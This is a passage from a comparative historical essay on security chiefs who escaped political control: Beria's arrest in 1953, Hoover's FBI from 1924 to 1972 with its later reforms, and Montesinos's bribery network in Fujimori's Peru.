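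Moskalenko arrested Beria at about one o'clock but could not take him out of the building, because MVD men still guarded the Kremlin. Beria kept asking to go to the toilet, apparently hoping to signal to them. Late in the evening one of Beria's deputy ministers arrived and demanded to know what was happening. Moskalenko put him on the telephone to Bulganin, who persuaded him to leave. Around midnight thirty armed officers from the air defence headquarters replaced the guards, and Moskalenko drove Beria to a military guardhouse and later moved him to an underground bunker.

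The army also secured Moscow. At Zhukov's suggestion, the leaders sent Artemyev to a military exercise and gave his command to Moskalenko, who stationed two tank divisions in the city. Troops surrounded the MVD's buildings. Knight writes that the operation succeeded "more by luck than anything else", and it could easily have failed during the eleven hours when a few officers held Beria among his own guards.

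The MVD did not fight back, although many of its officers idolised Beria. They had no orders, because the army had isolated Beria and the new leadership was arresting his closest aides. His senior deputies Sergei Kruglov and Ivan Serov cooperated in exchange for promotion. Torigian thinks the MVD's reluctance to fight a civil war against the army probably mattered more than any respect for institutions.

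### The July plenum and the trial

The Central Committee met in secret from 2 to 7 July to approve what the Presidium had done. Party rules gave Beria the right to attend, but the leaders kept him in custody. They probably did so because he could have exposed weak charges and made accusations of his own at the meeting. Fear of his troops is a weaker explanation, since he no longer commanded the police.

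The resolution accused Beria of trying to place the MVD above the party and of having it fabricate material on party members. It also accused him of stirring up hatred between nationalities, trying to make East Germany a bourgeois state and seeking personal ties with Yugoslavia's leaders. It claimed that he had spied in 1919 for the Musavat, an Azerbaijani nationalist party.

The claim that Beria used the MVD to bypass the party has the best support. In the CPSU Central Committee's *Beria is Condemned* (1953), the party secretary Nikolai Shatalin complains that Beria often appointed and removed people without the Central Committee's permission. Shatalin was an accuser, but Beria conceded part of the point in *Letter from Lavrentiy Beria to Georgii Malenkov* (1953), where he admitted that circulating MVD memoranda with party decisions had made the ministry appear to be correcting the parties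 in the republics. This is evidence of overreach, but it doesn't show that he had material fabricated.

The charge about Germany is much weaker. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the plenum that Beria had proposed to stop building socialism in East Germany "at the present time", and that he had changed the text to criticise only the "rapid" building of socialism. Kramer and the historian Aleksei Filitov have challenged the idea that Beria and Molotov differed fundamentally. Malenkov told the same plenum that Beria's position showed he was a "bourgeois degenerate". But by January 1955 Khrushchev had turned against Malenkov, and in the CPSU Central Committee's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955) he says that Malenkov had been entirely on Beria's side.

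Beria had a letter in his briefcase asking for a secret meeting with the Yugoslav leader, Tito. The letter suggests private diplomacy but is poor evidence of treason. Investigators found little to support the spying charge, and Mikoyan admitted at the plenum that there were no direct facts to prove it. Shatalin also read out a statement by the former head of Beria's guards about Beria's many sexual relationships, without mentioning that the man was in prison. Accusations of rape came up only at the trial. The speakers largely avoided the purges of 1937 and 1938, which Beria had carried out in Georgia, because discussing them would have raised questions about Stalin and themselves.

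The leaders replaced the chief prosecutor with Roman Rudenko, who knew Khrushchev from Ukraine, and made Moskalenko one of the eight judges. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Paper Details 1953 Arrest of Beria* describes a secret six-day trial in December. In the same newspaper's *Izvestia Relates Last Moments of Stalin’s Police Chief*, the marshal in charge of guarding Beria recalls that Beria "admitted nothing" and went on hunger strike for eleven days. According to official information cited by Marxistarkiv, a Swedish archive, Beria and six co-defendants were shot on 23 December, immediately after the verdict.

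### Was Beria planning a coup?

Khrushchev told the Central Committee that the leaders had caught Beria just as he was preparing to seize power. Khrushchev had earlier warned Malenkov that "special divisions" were coming to Moscow. Bulganin said that Beria had been collecting information on rocket weapons without the defence minister's knowledge. The CIA's *The Beria Purge* judged from Beria's appointments and purges that he seemed to be moving ahead in the contest for the leadership.

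All of this shows that Beria was expanding his power as a minister, but not that he had ordered anyone to take over the government. The MVD already had two divisions in Moscow. Torigian finds no reliable evidence of a planned coup. Beria came to the meeting in a worn-out suit without a tie and apparently suspected nothing. His accusers then had six months with his papers and staff, and a strong motive to look for a plan. At his trial, Beria admitted interfering in other people's work and courting popularity, but denied trying to seize power. Molotov later called the coup story "foolishness, but we believed it", and said that Beria was too dangerous for them to take the risk.

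The evidence therefore suggests that Beria's rivals struck first because they feared him. Their fear was reasonable, since he could have arrested any of them without warning, and nobody can know what he would have done a year later. He also had no convincing way to reassure them. He released Molotov's wife from prison, cleared the name of Kaganovich's dead brother and telephoned Khrushchev whenever a day passed without a call, but Khrushchev told the Central Committee that this friendliness had made him suspicious.

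Fear united Soviet leaders who did not trust one another, but they could not have removed Beria without the army. Malenkov said in 1957 that he and Khrushchev had been "without power or means" before Moskalenko agreed to help. Chun was in almost the opposite position, with his main rivals gone and friendly troops close by. Counterbalancing protected the Soviet leaders in 1953, but only because they were willing to break their party's rules, and it left them indebted to the generals.

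### Party control of state security

The generals soon gained from the arrest. Zhukov became a full member of the Central Committee, and Knight thinks the army gained its new political prominence in return for its help. The new leaders also stopped the eavesdropping on Zhukov and two other marshals, and destroyed the compromising material on Zhukov. They cut 8,704 people from the MVD and made an army general one of its deputy ministers. In Britain, the Commonwealth Relations Office (1953) warned that a split between the party and the army could have far-reaching consequences.

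In early 1954 the Soviet leaders moved state security out of the MVD and into a new Committee of State Security, the KGB, under Serov. This reversed the merger of March 1953, so the minister in charge of the ordinary police no longer ran the secret police as well. Kaganovich argued that a committee would be a department of the party, and so easier to control than a ministry.

Party control of the service meant that whoever led the party could also control the service. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Succession to Stalin* attributes the defeat of Malenkov, who resigned as premier in February 1955, to Khrushchev's revival of the party apparatus and its renewed control over the ministries, the army and the KGB. But party control of the KGB did not protect Khrushchev from the rest of the leadership, who removed him in 1964. The KGB played a decisive part in his removal.

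## The United States: Hoover's FBI, 1924 to 1972

J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the US federal government's main investigative agency, from 1924 until his death in May 1972, serving under eight presidents. He ran secret campaigns against American citizens that no president had ordered, and few officials tried to stop him. Unlike Beria, however, he had no army divisions, and he never tried to replace an elected government.

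Most of the evidence comes from a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The Church Committee's findings rest largely on internal FBI documents, though it also questioned officials under oath.

### How Hoover became independent

Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone chose Hoover to lead the bureau in 1924. According to a 2011 U.S. Senate report, the president did not make the appointment, and no law then required the Senate to approve it. Stone wanted the bureau to investigate only illegal conduct, and warned that "a secret police may become a menace to free government". This restriction lapsed in the 1930s, when President Franklin Roosevelt asked Hoover for intelligence on communists and fascists.

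The civil service rules that protected most federal employees did not cover FBI agents, so Hoover could hire, transfer and dismiss them almost at will. After a few decades, every senior official in the Bureau owed their career to him. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) cites testimony from William Sullivan, who headed domestic intelligence for ten years, that he never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a proposed action was lawful.

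Hoover kept "Official and Confidential" files in his own office, apart from the central records. In a 1966 memo included in the Church Committee's hearing exhibits, Sullivan conceded that "black bag" jobs, the bureau's term for burglaries to plant microphones or copy papers, were illegal. He also described a "Do Not File" procedure, under which a field office kept its record of the authorisation in a safe and later destroyed it, so an attorney general who searched the central files would have found no trace of the burglary.

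The bureau also collected information on politicians. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* describes how field offices sent headquarters a summary of whatever they held on each newly elected governor and member of Congress. The bureau's Crime Records Division kept these summaries for "congressional liaison", and the division's head said this work included "selling" hostile members on "liking the FBI". Many members of Congress believed the bureau had a file on them. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, said in 1971 that fear of surveillance could restrict a politician as effectively as surveillance itself.

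The Crime Records Division also managed Hoover's publicity. It reviewed scripts for radio and television programmes about the FBI, promoted the list of the ten most wanted fugitives and passed material to friendly reporters. It also kept a list of hostile people whom staff were not to contact, which had 332 names when the bureau abolished it in 1972. One was the mystery writer Rex Stout, whose novel *The Doorbell Rang* had portrayed the bureau unfavourably. Hoover's subordinates did not always obey him in such matters. Cartha DeLoach, a senior aide who dealt with the press, said that if he had followed every order to cut off critical newspapers, he would have had hardly any left to work with.

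### Political intelligence for presidents of both parties

Hoover made himself useful to every president he served from Roosevelt onwards. The usual favour was a "name check", in which the FBI searched its files for anything about a person without investigating whether old allegations were true. In 1940 Roosevelt's press secretary sent Hoover the names of 128 people who had sent telegrams criticising a speech on national defence, and according to Time the bureau checked all of them.

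Later presidents received more political intelligence from the FBI. In 1956 Hoover began sending reports on possible racial violence to Dwight Eisenhower's White House, but they soon covered which senators the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People planned to lobby. Under John F. Kennedy, the FBI investigated foreign lobbying on sugar imports, and its wiretaps revealed how members of Congress might vote. The FBI judged that the taps had "contributed heavily" to the passage of the administration's bill.

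Lyndon Johnson's staff asked the FBI for name checks on everyone in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election. They also asked it to compare senators' criticism of the Vietnam War with the Communist Party line. Richard Nixon's administration had the bureau tap fourteen officials and three journalists, ostensibly to find the source of leaks. The White House learned from the taps that a former defence secretary was writing an article against Nixon's Vietnam policy, and Nixon's aides discussed how to counter it.

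Hoover often sent political information without being asked. The Church Committee found no preference for either party, and concluded that the practice entrenched the bureau whoever was in power. Requests to the bureau also created evidence against the people who made them. In 1967 a White House aide told DeLoach that Johnson wanted no record of an inquiry into officials who had helped to investigate one of his former assistants, but DeLoach made a record anyway.

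Hoover could also refuse political leaders. In 1968 he declined to send a special squad to the Democratic convention for Vice President Hubert Humphrey, and told his Chicago office to stay out of politics. In 1970 Nixon approved a plan for more illegal mail opening and burglary, but withdrew his approval five days later after Hoover objected. Hoover's FBI therefore does not fit a single category in Keller's scheme. It acted as a political police when it checked names for the White House, but it also chose its own enemies, as an independent security state does.

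### The domestic files and COINTELPRO

By 1975 FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, 65,000 of which it had opened in 1972. The Church Committee counted 740,000 investigations of "subversive matters" and 190,000 of "extremist matters" between 1955 and 1975. These totals probably overstate the number of separate cases, because the bureau counted leads separately when different field offices followed them. But a typical file covered more than one person or group. At one point the bureau had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

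The investigations produced few prosecutions. The "subversive" cases rested mainly on laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government, but nobody had faced charges under those laws since 1957. Congress's auditors estimated that 1.3 per cent of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction, and that about 2 per cent gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI objected that the sample concentrated on individuals rather than groups. The committee did credit informants with stopping several attacks, including a plan to ambush police officers.

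From 1956 the bureau also tried to damage its targets directly, through a set of secret programmes called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". FBI officials traced the first programme to Supreme Court rulings that had made it nearly impossible to prosecute members of the Communist Party. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) found that headquarters had approved 2,370 actions in five programmes:

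| Programme | Years |
|---|---|
| Communist Party, USA | 1956–71 |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 |
| White hate groups | 1964–71 |
| Black nationalist "hate groups" | 1967–71 |
| New Left | 1968–71 |

Some targets, such as the Ku Klux Klan, were violent. But the bureau also listed the nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) among its "hate groups", and nobody there could define the New Left except as "more or less an attitude". Agents posted anonymous letters accusing activists of adultery, pressed employers to dismiss people, and had the tax authorities audit a professor to distract him from politics. They also falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers, which could have got them killed. The head of the racial intelligence section was sure that nobody had died as a result, but when asked whether this was luck or planning, he replied that "it just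 happened that way".

The bureau told some attorneys general and members of Congress about the programmes against communists and white hate groups, but left out the dangerous techniques. There is no record that any of them asked for more information. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the bureau was doing, and another that political reality would have prevented him from stopping it. COINTELPRO ended because activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent stolen documents to the press. HeinOnline (2026) describes how this exposure, followed by the Watergate scandal, increased demands for oversight.

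### The campaign against Martin Luther King Jr.

In 1962 the FBI opened a security investigation of the SCLC, King's civil rights organisation. The National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records* says the bureau suspected that King was taking advice from two communist associates. This was a conventional reason for a counterintelligence inquiry during the Cold War, but according to *The New York Review of Books*, the bureau never substantiated its charges against King.

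In August 1963 Sullivan's division reported that communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement had been an "obvious failure", but Hoover rejected this conclusion. A week later, just after King's "I have a dream" speech, the division called King the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". The facts had not changed much, but Sullivan's career depended on Hoover. Hoover later told Congress that communist influence on the movement was "vitally important".

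To tap King's telephones, the bureau needed approval from the attorney general, the president's brother Robert Kennedy. He turned down a request that summer but agreed in October. Courtney Evans, an FBI official, told the Church Committee that the documents confirmed Kennedy had approved taps on King and on SCLC offices in Atlanta and New York. The bureau also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms. It did not need separate approval for these, because in 1954 the attorney general had left the use of microphones in national security cases to the bureau's "intelligent restraint".

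By early 1964 the FBI aimed to destroy King's reputation. Days after *Time* named him Man of the Year, FBI officials decided to "take him off his pedestal" and promote their own choice of leader for black Americans in his place. They spread damaging material about his private life to members of Congress, churches, universities, foreign leaders and the press. They stopped a national magazine from publishing an article by King by going through its chairman. The bureau also posted King a recording from the hotel microphones with a note, which he and his advisers understood as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself.

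The surveillance was politically valuable to Johnson. At the 1964 Democratic convention, black activists from Mississippi challenged their state's all-white delegation, and FBI agents reported to the White House which governors King might ask for support. Johnson and Robert Kennedy had the authority to restrain Hoover, but they also received political information from the surveillance.

King stayed at the head of the SCLC and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1964, so the campaign did not achieve its main aim. It continued until his murder in April 1968. A month earlier, headquarters had justified the campaign to field offices by warning that King could become a "messiah" for black nationalists if he abandoned nonviolence.

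### Did blackmail keep Hoover in office?

A common explanation for Hoover's long tenure is that he had compromising information on every president. The Los Angeles Times article *Kennedys and Hoover* gives some support to this view. During the Second World War, FBI agents who suspected a Danish journalist, Inga Arvad, of spying recorded her with John F. Kennedy, then a young naval officer. When Kennedy won the presidency in 1960, Hoover had the recordings brought to him. The article also links Robert Kennedy's change of mind about the King wiretaps to a potential scandal in October 1963 that strengthened Hoover's position. The timing suggests a connection, but Robert Kennedy had his own reasons to want the wiretaps. The administration had just proposed a civil rights bill, and proof that a communist was close to King could have led to its defeat.

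The historian Beverly Gage prefers a simpler explanation in *G-Man*, her 2022 biography of Hoover, arguing that he lasted because presidents, members of Congress and ordinary voters wanted him there. In the Niskanen Center's *The paradoxical life of J. Edgar Hoover*, Gage says that he was popular with both parties for most of his career. Senate Judiciary Committee (1974) records that Johnson and Nixon both issued orders exempting Hoover from compulsory retirement at 70. A president who wanted him gone only had to let the retirement law take effect. But the exemptions support Gage's argument less than they seem to, because a president who feared Hoover would have signed the same order.

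According to the Claremont Review of Books, Gage finds no evidence that Hoover owed his influence to blackmail. That goes further than Gage does, since she writes that Hoover "was skilled in such arts". Ronald Kessler, who wrote *The Secrets of the FBI*, insists in The Washington Times (2022) that Hoover did use his files to keep his job. The question is hard to settle, partly because Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed his personal files after he died. She testified that they contained only private papers.

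Gage's explanation fits most of the 48 years better. Blackmail cannot explain why Hoover was popular with voters, or why presidents kept asking him for favours. Fear probably mattered more towards the end. When Nixon was considering dismissing Hoover, he told aides that Hoover might "pull down the temple with him, including me", according to a review of *G-Man* on the site Disqus Refugees. Hoover did not need to make a threat, because by then he knew about the wiretaps that Nixon's own staff had requested.

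Hoover's popularity also depended partly on secrecy. NPR's *Biography traces public support for J. Edgar Hoover* (2022) notes that many Americans understood much of what he was doing and approved. They knew that he opposed communism and distrusted King, whom he publicly called a liar in 1964. But their support does not show that they would have accepted the recording sent to King or the false accusations of informing, which they did not know about.

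### The reforms and how they have held up

Congress began with the director's post. A 1968 law had the president appoint Hoover's successors with the Senate's consent, and a 1976 law limited directors to a single ten-year term. Fordham Law finds from the legislative history that Congress wanted to restrain presidents as well as directors. The limit would keep a director from staying for decades, and a term longer than two presidential terms would discourage presidents from treating the post as a political appointment.

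The limit on directors' terms has worked. Robert Mueller, the longest-serving director since Hoover, stayed for twelve years and needed a special act of Congress for the last two. The protection against presidents is weaker because, as *FBI Directorship* (Chu and Hogue, 2011) points out, the law sets no conditions on a president's power to dismiss a director. Donald Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term. Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, resigned in January 2025 after Trump announced that he would replace him with Kash Patel, whom Fox News (*Kash Patel*, 2026) describes as a longtime Trump ally.

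Nine agents and analysts whom the FBI fired in February 2026 are now suing. They had worked on the investigation into classified documents at Trump's Florida home, which led to criminal charges that a judge dismissed in 2024. They say they were assigned to the case and lost their jobs because the administration demanded personal loyalty to Trump (Associated Press, *FBI agents and analysts fired for roles in Trump classified files probe*, 2026). Patel has told Congress that the employees he fired had "weaponized" the bureau, so each side accuses the other of using the FBI for political ends. Senators can question Patel about this, but they cannot make him answer fully. At a hearing in September, he would not say whether agents would be at polling places in the November elections (Murray, *Patel won't say whether FBI agents will be at the polls*, 2026).

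The Senate and the House set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. Before then, the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained that the attorney general had denied it proper access to the FBI's investigative files. The Church Committee wanted a law that would confine domestic investigations to criminal conduct and foreign spying. Congress never passed a general charter for the FBI, which follows guidelines that an attorney general can rewrite.

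The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps people in the United States for foreign intelligence. An attorney general's signature alone would no longer be enough for taps like those on King. But the court usually hears only the government's side, so it depends on honest applications. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The inspector general found no documentary evidence that political bias had caused the bureau to open the investigation.

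The main dispute in 2026 is over Section 702, a 2008 addition to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Some of those communications are with Americans, and critics in both parties want the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. Supporters say that this could slow urgent investigations and that the programme is vital for stopping terrorist attacks. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined Democrats on 5 June to block an extension. The House rejected a short extension six days later, which left Section 702 due to expire for the first time on 12 June. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the deadlock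 to a separate dispute over who should be acting head of the intelligence community. An expiry date forces the agencies to return to Congress to renew their powers, which Hoover rarely had to do, but it also means that unrelated political disputes can put those powers at risk.

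## Peru: Montesinos and the intelligence service, 1990 to 2000

Vladimiro Montesinos controlled Peru's National Intelligence Service (SIN) for almost ten years without ever being its legal head, unlike Hoover, who held the post from which he ran the FBI. Montesinos held no elected office, and his position depended on President Alberto Fujimori, who governed from July 1990 to November 2000. During those years Peru had courts, elections, a private press and, except for a break in 1992, a working Congress. Montesinos left these institutions in place and bribed the people who ran them.

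### How an adviser took over the service

The army expelled Montesinos, then a captain, in 1977 on charges of selling secret documents to the United States. In the 1980s he became a lawyer for drug traffickers. *El Servicio de Inteligencia Nacional*, a chapter of the judgment from Fujimori's later trial by a special chamber of Peru's Supreme Court, traces Montesinos's rise. By the 1990 election he was already an informant for the national intelligence service (SIN). He brought the agency official files, which its staff copied overnight so that he could return them the next day.

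Fujimori was a political novice without an established party. Between the two rounds of the election, a legislator and two journalists accused him on television of tax fraud. A campaign worker recommended Montesinos as a lawyer, and he resolved the problem. According to an army intelligence report in Feinstein (2000), a collection of declassified American documents on Montesinos, he instead defended Fujimori's wife in a case about property deals. In both versions, he won Fujimori's trust by solving a private legal problem. He then introduced Fujimori to several generals, including the future defence minister, according to another chapter of the judgment published by the Poder Judicial, Peru's judiciary.

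Fujimori wanted to make Montesinos head of the SIN, but the prime minister objected, so Montesinos became an adviser to its leadership instead. Army intelligence had written a note on Montesinos's past, and the first vice-president testified that he gave it to Fujimori in person.

The prime minister's objection made little difference. In January 1991 General Julio Salazar Monroe became the SIN's official head, with Montesinos's backing. Salazar opened meetings, but Montesinos led them, and the directors brought SIN matters to him. The Supreme Court concluded that Salazar was chief in name only and that Montesinos actually ran the service. The arrangement left less evidence because Montesinos could give orders orally.

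### The self-coup of April 1992

In 1990 the law limited the SIN to strategic intelligence on non-military matters, and each armed service ran its own intelligence branch. Montesinos had SIN lawyers draft a replacement, which Fujimori issued in November 1991 under powers that Congress had delegated to him. The new law put the SIN in charge of all military and police intelligence and let it run its own operations. The SIN answered only to the president, and its budget was secret. Public and private organisations had to give it any information it requested or face criminal penalties.

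Congress repealed the law within weeks. On 5 April 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution. In July his emergency government restored the law and gave the SIN even wider powers.

The intelligence law was probably not the main reason for the self-coup. According to Mauceri's *State Reform, Coalitions, and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru*, Fujimori blamed corrupt parties, resistance in Congress to his economic programme, and the insurgency of the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. Mauceri also points to the decay of the state, whose tax revenue had fallen by more than half during the 1980s. Congress had used its legal power against the SIN, but when Fujimori shut Congress down in the self-coup, the armed forces supported him and polls found that up to 75 per cent of Peruvians approved.

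Fujimori also gained control over the judges. By 1997, 73 per cent of them held only provisional posts, from which the government could dismiss them. He had already restored elections and had won a second term in 1995, helped by the capture of the Shining Path's leader and a fall in inflation from over 7,000 per cent to about 10 per cent.

### Control of the army

The army could have stopped Montesinos, and some officers wanted to. In October 1990 retired generals told American intelligence officers that the SIN was "in effect running the state", and hinted that the army might step in. A coup attempt by a group of officers failed in November 1992. An American document from the following month reports that Montesinos supervised the torture of the plotters to make them name opposition politicians as accomplices. The army denied it, but the document describes the use of torture as plausible.

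Montesinos protected himself mainly through promotions. The decrees of November 1991 let the president choose the heads of the armed services and keep them for as long as he liked, and Fujimori followed Montesinos's advice. By 2000 Montesinos's appointees held all 17 top military posts. Thirteen had been his classmates at the military academy and one was his brother-in-law. Chun had also relied on his classmates, but Montesinos had years to put his in place. A general whom he forced to retire complained that he promoted "the mediocre and the weak". The general had a grievance, but the policy would have made sense, because officers who owed their rank to Montesinos had more to lose if he fell. Senior officers could also reach the president only through Montesinos, so Fujimori depended on him for his view of the army.

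The United States could have applied pressure from outside. The Drug Enforcement Administration looked into a trafficker's claim in 1996 that he had paid Montesinos $50,000 a month. But the CIA valued Montesinos as an ally against drugs and reportedly paid him millions of dollars. In 1998 its station chief in Lima wrote to him praising his "leadership, dedication, and professionalism".

### Who controlled whom

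After his fall from power, Fujimori claimed that nobody had imagined Montesinos was working for himself. Montesinos used to boast that the president was "completely malleable". Peru's Supreme Court rejected both accounts and treated Montesinos as a direct subordinate who reported to Fujimori and accounted to him for the SIN's secret funds.

Rafael Merino Bartet, a political adviser at the SIN, told a congressional inquiry that Montesinos was at first subordinate to Fujimori, later made decisions together with him, and in the last year began to act on his own. His account fits the evidence best. The court was mainly judging Fujimori's responsibility for crimes early in his presidency, when Montesinos was still plainly his agent. Fujimori began by using the intelligence service against his opponents, and by the end he was afraid to dismiss Montesinos.

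### The bribes

The best evidence on how Montesinos controlled the civilian institutions comes from his own records. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses them to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term. The records include signed receipts, written contracts and transcripts of 66 recorded meetings. The paper also draws on testimony, checked against other sources where possible because the witnesses had reasons to lie. Congress held more than 1,600 of the tapes but had released only a fraction.

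| Recipients | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | Over $3 million |

Montesinos paid judges bribes worth two or three times their official salaries. One congresswoman held out for three weeks and got $50,000 a month. He also paid members of Fujimori's own party and cabinet, including a prime minister who confessed to receiving $30,000 a month.

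Legislators who changed sides signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party, and a promise on their honour. One, Mario González Inga, promised to "directly receive instructions" from Montesinos. Montesinos's contract with Channel 2 let him review each day's news before it aired and barred the channel from mentioning a candidate without his written approval. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 per cent a day. Tabloids charged by the item, and one received $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

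The SIN supplied much of Montesinos's money. Its budget grew more than fiftyfold during the decade, and by 2000 he could spend about $1.1 million of it a month without accounting to Congress. Other ministries and the armed forces secretly passed him another $750,000 a month. His bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, put the total at $8 million to $9 million a month, including money from arms deals and other illegal business.

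### Why television cost the most

McMillan and Zoido infer from these prices that television was the check on his power that Montesinos feared most. Economists call this approach revealed preference, which means judging how much people value something by what they will pay for it.

They give two explanations for why television owners were paid more than legislators and judges. Montesinos needed only some of the legislators and judges. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority, and Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch and five more to stay in their parties as informants. Others were willing to sell, so no single legislator could charge much. But he had to buy every television channel with a large audience, because one that refused could broadcast what the others had suppressed, so each owner could demand a high price.

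Their other explanation is that people are more likely to protest against a government if they expect many others to join them. A broadcast helps because viewers learn about the abuse and know that everyone else has learned about it too. Judges and opposition politicians depend on this threat of exposure, so McMillan and Zoido think that controlling the courts was worthless to Montesinos without the media. They write the value of control as *V*(*M*, *J*), where *M* is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if not, and *J* is the same for the judiciary. They claim that *V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) > 0, while *V*(0, 1) = 0.

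However, the bargaining explanation weakens the inference from prices. Montesinos could pay each legislator little because he had others to choose from, even if he needed their votes. A low price therefore does not show that Congress was harmless. Congress had been a serious obstacle in December 1991, and Fujimori got rid of it by force. The price data begin six years later, when most judges could be dismissed at will, so they measure the strength of courts and a legislature that the government had already weakened.

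The data have other limits. Television owners were richer than judges and may have wanted larger bribes for that reason alone, although McMillan and Zoido note that the channels were heavily in debt. The total for judges is partly a guess, because no amounts are recorded for 26 of those reported to have taken bribes. The figures also count only cash, leaving out Montesinos's favours, such as jobs, court rulings and government advertising. The army is missing from the table because he rewarded officers with promotions.

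The bribe prices also leave out people who refused. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down an offer of $19 million for a veto over the channel's news. In 1997, after the channel reported on Montesinos's income and on the torture of SIN agents, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship. Foreigners could not legally own a channel, so a friendly judge gave control to the minority shareholders. Montesinos could punish a broadcaster this way only because he already controlled the courts, which suggests that the judiciary was worth more to him than the bribes he paid judges imply.

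The evidence suggests that during the campaign for Fujimori's third term, Montesinos worried about television more than anything else. He spent most of his known bribe money on it and claimed to meet the station owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news.

### Why Montesinos recorded his own crimes

No court would have enforced these contracts, so Montesinos needed other ways to make people keep their promises. He paid most of them monthly, which meant that anyone who defected lost the rest of the money. He also filmed them taking the cash and told some of them that he had done so.

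Unlike Hoover's files on other people's secrets, the tapes also incriminated Montesinos himself. Neither he nor the people he bribed could expose the other without admitting their own guilt. McMillan and Zoido point out that he could therefore use the tapes as a threat only if everything was collapsing anyway. But the tapes also gave him the power to destroy President Fujimori, who therefore could not safely dismiss him. Montesinos also had a practical reason to record, since he was dealing with more than 1,600 people and needed to remember what each had promised.

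Montesinos also blackmailed people with recordings from a brothel where SIN agents had hidden cameras. Military officers were reportedly among those he threatened.

### The tape of September 2000

Montesinos used his own office to store the evidence against everyone, and Pinchi Pinchi could reach it there. She took a tape of him paying Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman, $15,000 to join Fujimori's party. Two other opposition congressmen obtained the tape, and one showed it at a press conference in Lima on 14 September 2000. The cable channel Canal N broadcast it that evening (Feinstein, *The Peruvian Townsend Commission Report and Declassified U.S. Documentation*, 2002).

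Canal N had never taken Montesinos's money. It belonged to *El Comercio*, an old and financially sound newspaper whose owners may have cared too much about its reputation to accept a bribe. Montesinos may also have thought a channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers was not worth bribing.

Montesinos told the owners of the larger channels to play the story down and warned them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." But activists had set up large screens in the streets to show Canal N to people without cable, and the other channels soon broadcast the tape too. The owners probably saw that silence no longer protected them. Fear of exposure had kept people loyal while the government looked secure, but once it seemed likely to fall, they had a reason to abandon it before others did. When Fujimori threatened to dismiss him, Montesinos answered that he could "set the prairie on fire".

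The tape was one of several causes of the government's fall. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 per cent a year since 1998, and a blatantly rigged election in May had already brought protesters into the streets. *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government* also attributes the regime's end partly to its own electoral and institutional rules. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma stayed in office after secret recordings were released the same year, despite large protests.

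Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned from there in November. Congress rejected his resignation and voted on 21 November to remove him as morally unfit, according to the National Security Archive. Montesinos had bought a majority in that Congress months before. According to the Poder Judicial, Merino Bartet testified that Montesinos ordered the SIN's computer memories wiped as the government began to fall. Montesinos also fled, but Venezuela arrested him and he returned to Peru to stand trial. Peru abolished the SIN.

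### The convictions

One of Montesinos's first convictions was for usurping authority, because he had run the service without the legal right to. Investigators traced more than $200 million to his foreign bank accounts, and about 1,600 people in his network faced criminal charges. A special tribunal found Fujimori guilty of human rights crimes, as beSpacific reports in *Fujimori Found Guilty of Human Rights Crimes*.

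Montesinos's longest sentences are for killings by the Colina group, a secret army unit that operated under Fujimori. La Prensa Austral's *Confirman que Vladimiro Montesinos, exasesor de Alberto Fujimori, continuará en prisión* (2026) lists a 25-year sentence that covers the Barrios Altos massacre and one of 19 years and eight months, from January 2024, for the Pativilca and La Cantuta killings. In July 2026 the Supreme Court annulled his acquittal over the 1992 murder of the union leader Pedro Huilca, according to ABC Color's *Justicia peruana anula absolución de Vladimiro Montesino por asesinato de sindicalista* (2026), so he may yet face another sentence.

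Montesinos, now 81, asked the courts to merge his two long sentences, which would have freed him this year. Prosecutors supported the request, and some of his followers were already promoting him as an adviser to the new president, Fujimori's daughter Keiko. But in November a court ruled by majority that the sentences must be added together, up to a limit of 35 years. The ruling keeps him in prison until 30 September 2037, as Romero Calle (2026) reports in *Ex asesor presidencial Vladimiro Montesinos permanecerá en prisión hasta septiembre de 2037*.

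## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

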